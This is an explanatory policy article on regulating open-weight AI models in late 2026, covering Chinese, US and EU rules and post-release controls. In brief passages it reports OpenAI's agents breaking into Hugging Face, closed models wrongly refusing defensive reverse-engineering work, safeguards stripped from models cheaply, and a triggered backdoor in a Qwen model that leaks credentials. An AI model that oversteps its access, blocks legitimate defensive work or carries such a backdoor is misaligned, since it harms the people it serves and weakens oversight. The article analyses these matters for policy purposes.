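After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done, partly by reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works. According to CBS News, advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked this work because their safeguards wrongly flagged it as an attempt to build an exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, and Axios identifies one as GLM-5.2.

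An investigator examining malicious code and a criminal improving it may send a model the same file, so a provider can mistake one for the other. It can reduce these mistakes by vetting security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted version of the model. But a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have been vetted, and it can't wait a week for approval.

The case gives less support for publishing every stronger model at once. GLM-5.2 was good enough to help even though it was about four months behind the best closed models in cyber skill. Hugging Face's experience shows the value of having a capable model that no provider can block, but not that the benefit of releasing the next, stronger model outweighs what attackers gain from it.

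### Anthropic's position and the real disagreement

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply disputing the claim that open weights help people build better safeguards. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make that work harder, CBS News reports.

Both claims about safeguards are plausible, because one may be about inventing them and the other about putting them into use. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model directly and invent safeguards that its developer missed. Safeguards are easier to put into use with a hosted model, because the provider can apply them to every customer at once.

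The letter's supporters don't deny the risk, and developers of closed models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published weights too. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when nobody knows whether a new model will help defenders or attackers more. Supporters of openness argue that attackers will get capable tools anyway, so defenders should have them too. Those who favour restriction respond that a developer can release withheld weights later but can't recall weights it has already released.

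Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position. It calls banning open models a terrible idea, but says the industry campaign went too far because open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. On this view, a developer would have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release, whether or not it publishes the weights.

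This requirement affects hosted and open-weight developers differently. A company that hosts its model can meet it partly with monitoring and filters, but a company that publishes weights can't count on either. If its model has strong attack skills, it might have to remove them or withhold the weights. If nobody can remove those skills reliably, the requirement could amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models, even if it doesn't mention one.

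### What governments had done by December

Governments proposed far more than they put into force. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| China: registration before exporting listed technologies | In force since 16 October | Giving regulators information |
| China: export bans and licences for certain AI technologies | Draft; comments closed on 15 November | Preventing misuse and keeping control of valuable technology |
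| US: House committees' report on Chinese open-weight models | Published in November; recommendations only | Mostly reducing dependence |
| US: public disclosure when companies use Chinese models | Under discussion | Reducing dependence |
| US: rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres | Interim rule, issued on 16 November | Limiting Chinese developers' computing power |
| EU: AI Act duties for general-purpose models | In force | Safety, regardless of a model's country of origin |

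### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries to the country's list of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI entries and require a licence to export the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

One of the bans covers AI that generates malicious code or keeps changing it to avoid detection. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban applies only if the technology meets certain performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence if they reached specified benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal link this lighter treatment to defenders' use of the same tools.

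The draft would also require licences for the weights and other core technology of leading models. According to Akin, a model would qualify by meeting any one of three thresholds, which are at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computation threshold by 20 October, with the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the threshold for weights.

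None of these thresholds measures attack skill directly. GLM-5.3 is skilled at attacks but has well under 2 trillion weights. The draft might still cover it through the top-ten test or the entry on finding flaws, depending on how regulators apply them.

China's proposed export controls on AI technology would restrict the publication of weights only lightly. Technologies already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted AI technology, which would let exports go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them, according to its answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Offering a restricted model to foreigners through a hosted interface would not count as exporting it, but installing it on a foreign customer's servers would.

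This treatment is close to backwards for preventing misuse, because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The treatment makes more sense if China also wants its open models to spread abroad while it keeps track of private transfers. The ministry gave both security and support for open-source development as reasons for the proposal.

The rules for banned technologies are less clear. Akin describes automatic licensing as a possibility only for restricted technologies, but says the exemption for public material covers every AI entry. A developer that published a banned malware tool for the first time might therefore be breaking the rule or exempting the tool from it. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

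The registration requirement already applies. Companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing its use there, including for exports begun but not finished by 16 October. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the bans and licences as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

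Ding and Anderson present the weaker attack skills of recent Chinese models as following the proposal. Moonshot probably wasn't just reacting to the published draft, because it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week later, which isn't enough time to filter the training data and train the model. However, the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal before it was published.

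### The United States

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China is mainly about American dependence on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that Chinese developers could raise prices or restrict access once American companies rely on their models. The recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, and penalising illicit distillation.

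The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A model can be harder to trace than a radio on a tower, as the chairmen say, because people rename and adapt copies. But a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running that version without Alibaba's help, even if Alibaba stops publishing new ones. The company still depends on Alibaba for improvements, and may have to spend months moving to another model.

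The report also says someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. It describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an AI penetration-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. These attacks are more serious than the LameHug case, but they don't show that open weights were essential. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, and the accounts don't make clear which version the attackers used.

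A committee report can't change the law. Both chairmen who led the investigation are Republicans, and Democrats won the House and Senate in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new majority's plans for AI were still unclear.

The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Qwen powers its customer service agent. Three people described the plan to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said sanctions over distillation were possible, but officials had not imposed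 any on Chinese AI companies.

Any American law requiring a licence to publish weights might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to meet the first two requirements. They lose this exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They then have to evaluate the model, reduce serious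 risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model would.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The largest Chinese models were trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the one in China's draft. Publishing their weights would therefore not exempt them from the EU's stricter duties.

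The Act does much less to constrain people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is nearly 7 × 10²⁴. A few thousand dollars of rented computing provides very roughly 10²¹ operations, thousands of times less. Someone removing a model's refusals would normally stay far below the threshold, and a criminal wouldn't comply with the Act anyway.

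### Misuse and dependence

Rules against misuse and rules against dependence can conflict. Suppose an American company published a model with the same skills as GLM-5.3. Criminals could use it just as easily, but the disclosure plan wouldn't apply to it, and the House committees might welcome it as the American alternative they want. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce dependence on China, but the risk of misuse would stay about the same if the new models were equally capable, and increase if they were better at attacks.

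Neither kind of rule fully protects users from models with hidden backdoors. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery put one in a small Qwen model, and a certain trigger made the model leak a project's credentials while running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Anyone can tamper with a downloadable model in this way, wherever it came from, so knowing that a company uses Qwen isn't enough to tell whether its copy is safe. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file matches the one the developer published, but not whether the developer put something harmful in the model.

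### What anyone can still control after publication

The developer cannot control private copies of the weights, but Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where someone can still restrict access.

Companies that host models can monitor customers, close accounts and remove dangerous versions from their sites. CBS News reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a common label for models modified to stop refusing requests, finds more than 8,000 models. Removing these would inconvenience a beginner, but a skilled attacker could make one privately or get a copy from someone else. Controls on hosting are most effective against people who don't own the computers needed to run a model, particularly one as large as Kimi K3.

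Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors this approach over export controls, which it describes as costly and ineffective. It argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

Governments can also restrict computing power. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A revised bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would go further and permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. Lawmakers were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

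Such limits could slow the training of the next large model, which needs thousands of chips for months, but they do little to restrict the use of models that are already public. Each of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing, and a cloud company can't easily tell an attacker spending that much from a small business testing software.

Faster patching works whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. It also doesn't require finding the attacker first. Its main weakness is that it depends on millions of separate owners, some of whom run equipment that its maker no longer updates.

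Police and security companies can still investigate an attack by following stolen money, seizing servers and studying the software that intruders leave behind. The reports about DeepSeek show that they can sometimes identify the model too. But an investigation usually begins after someone has been harmed, and arresting one user doesn't affect anyone else's copy of the model.
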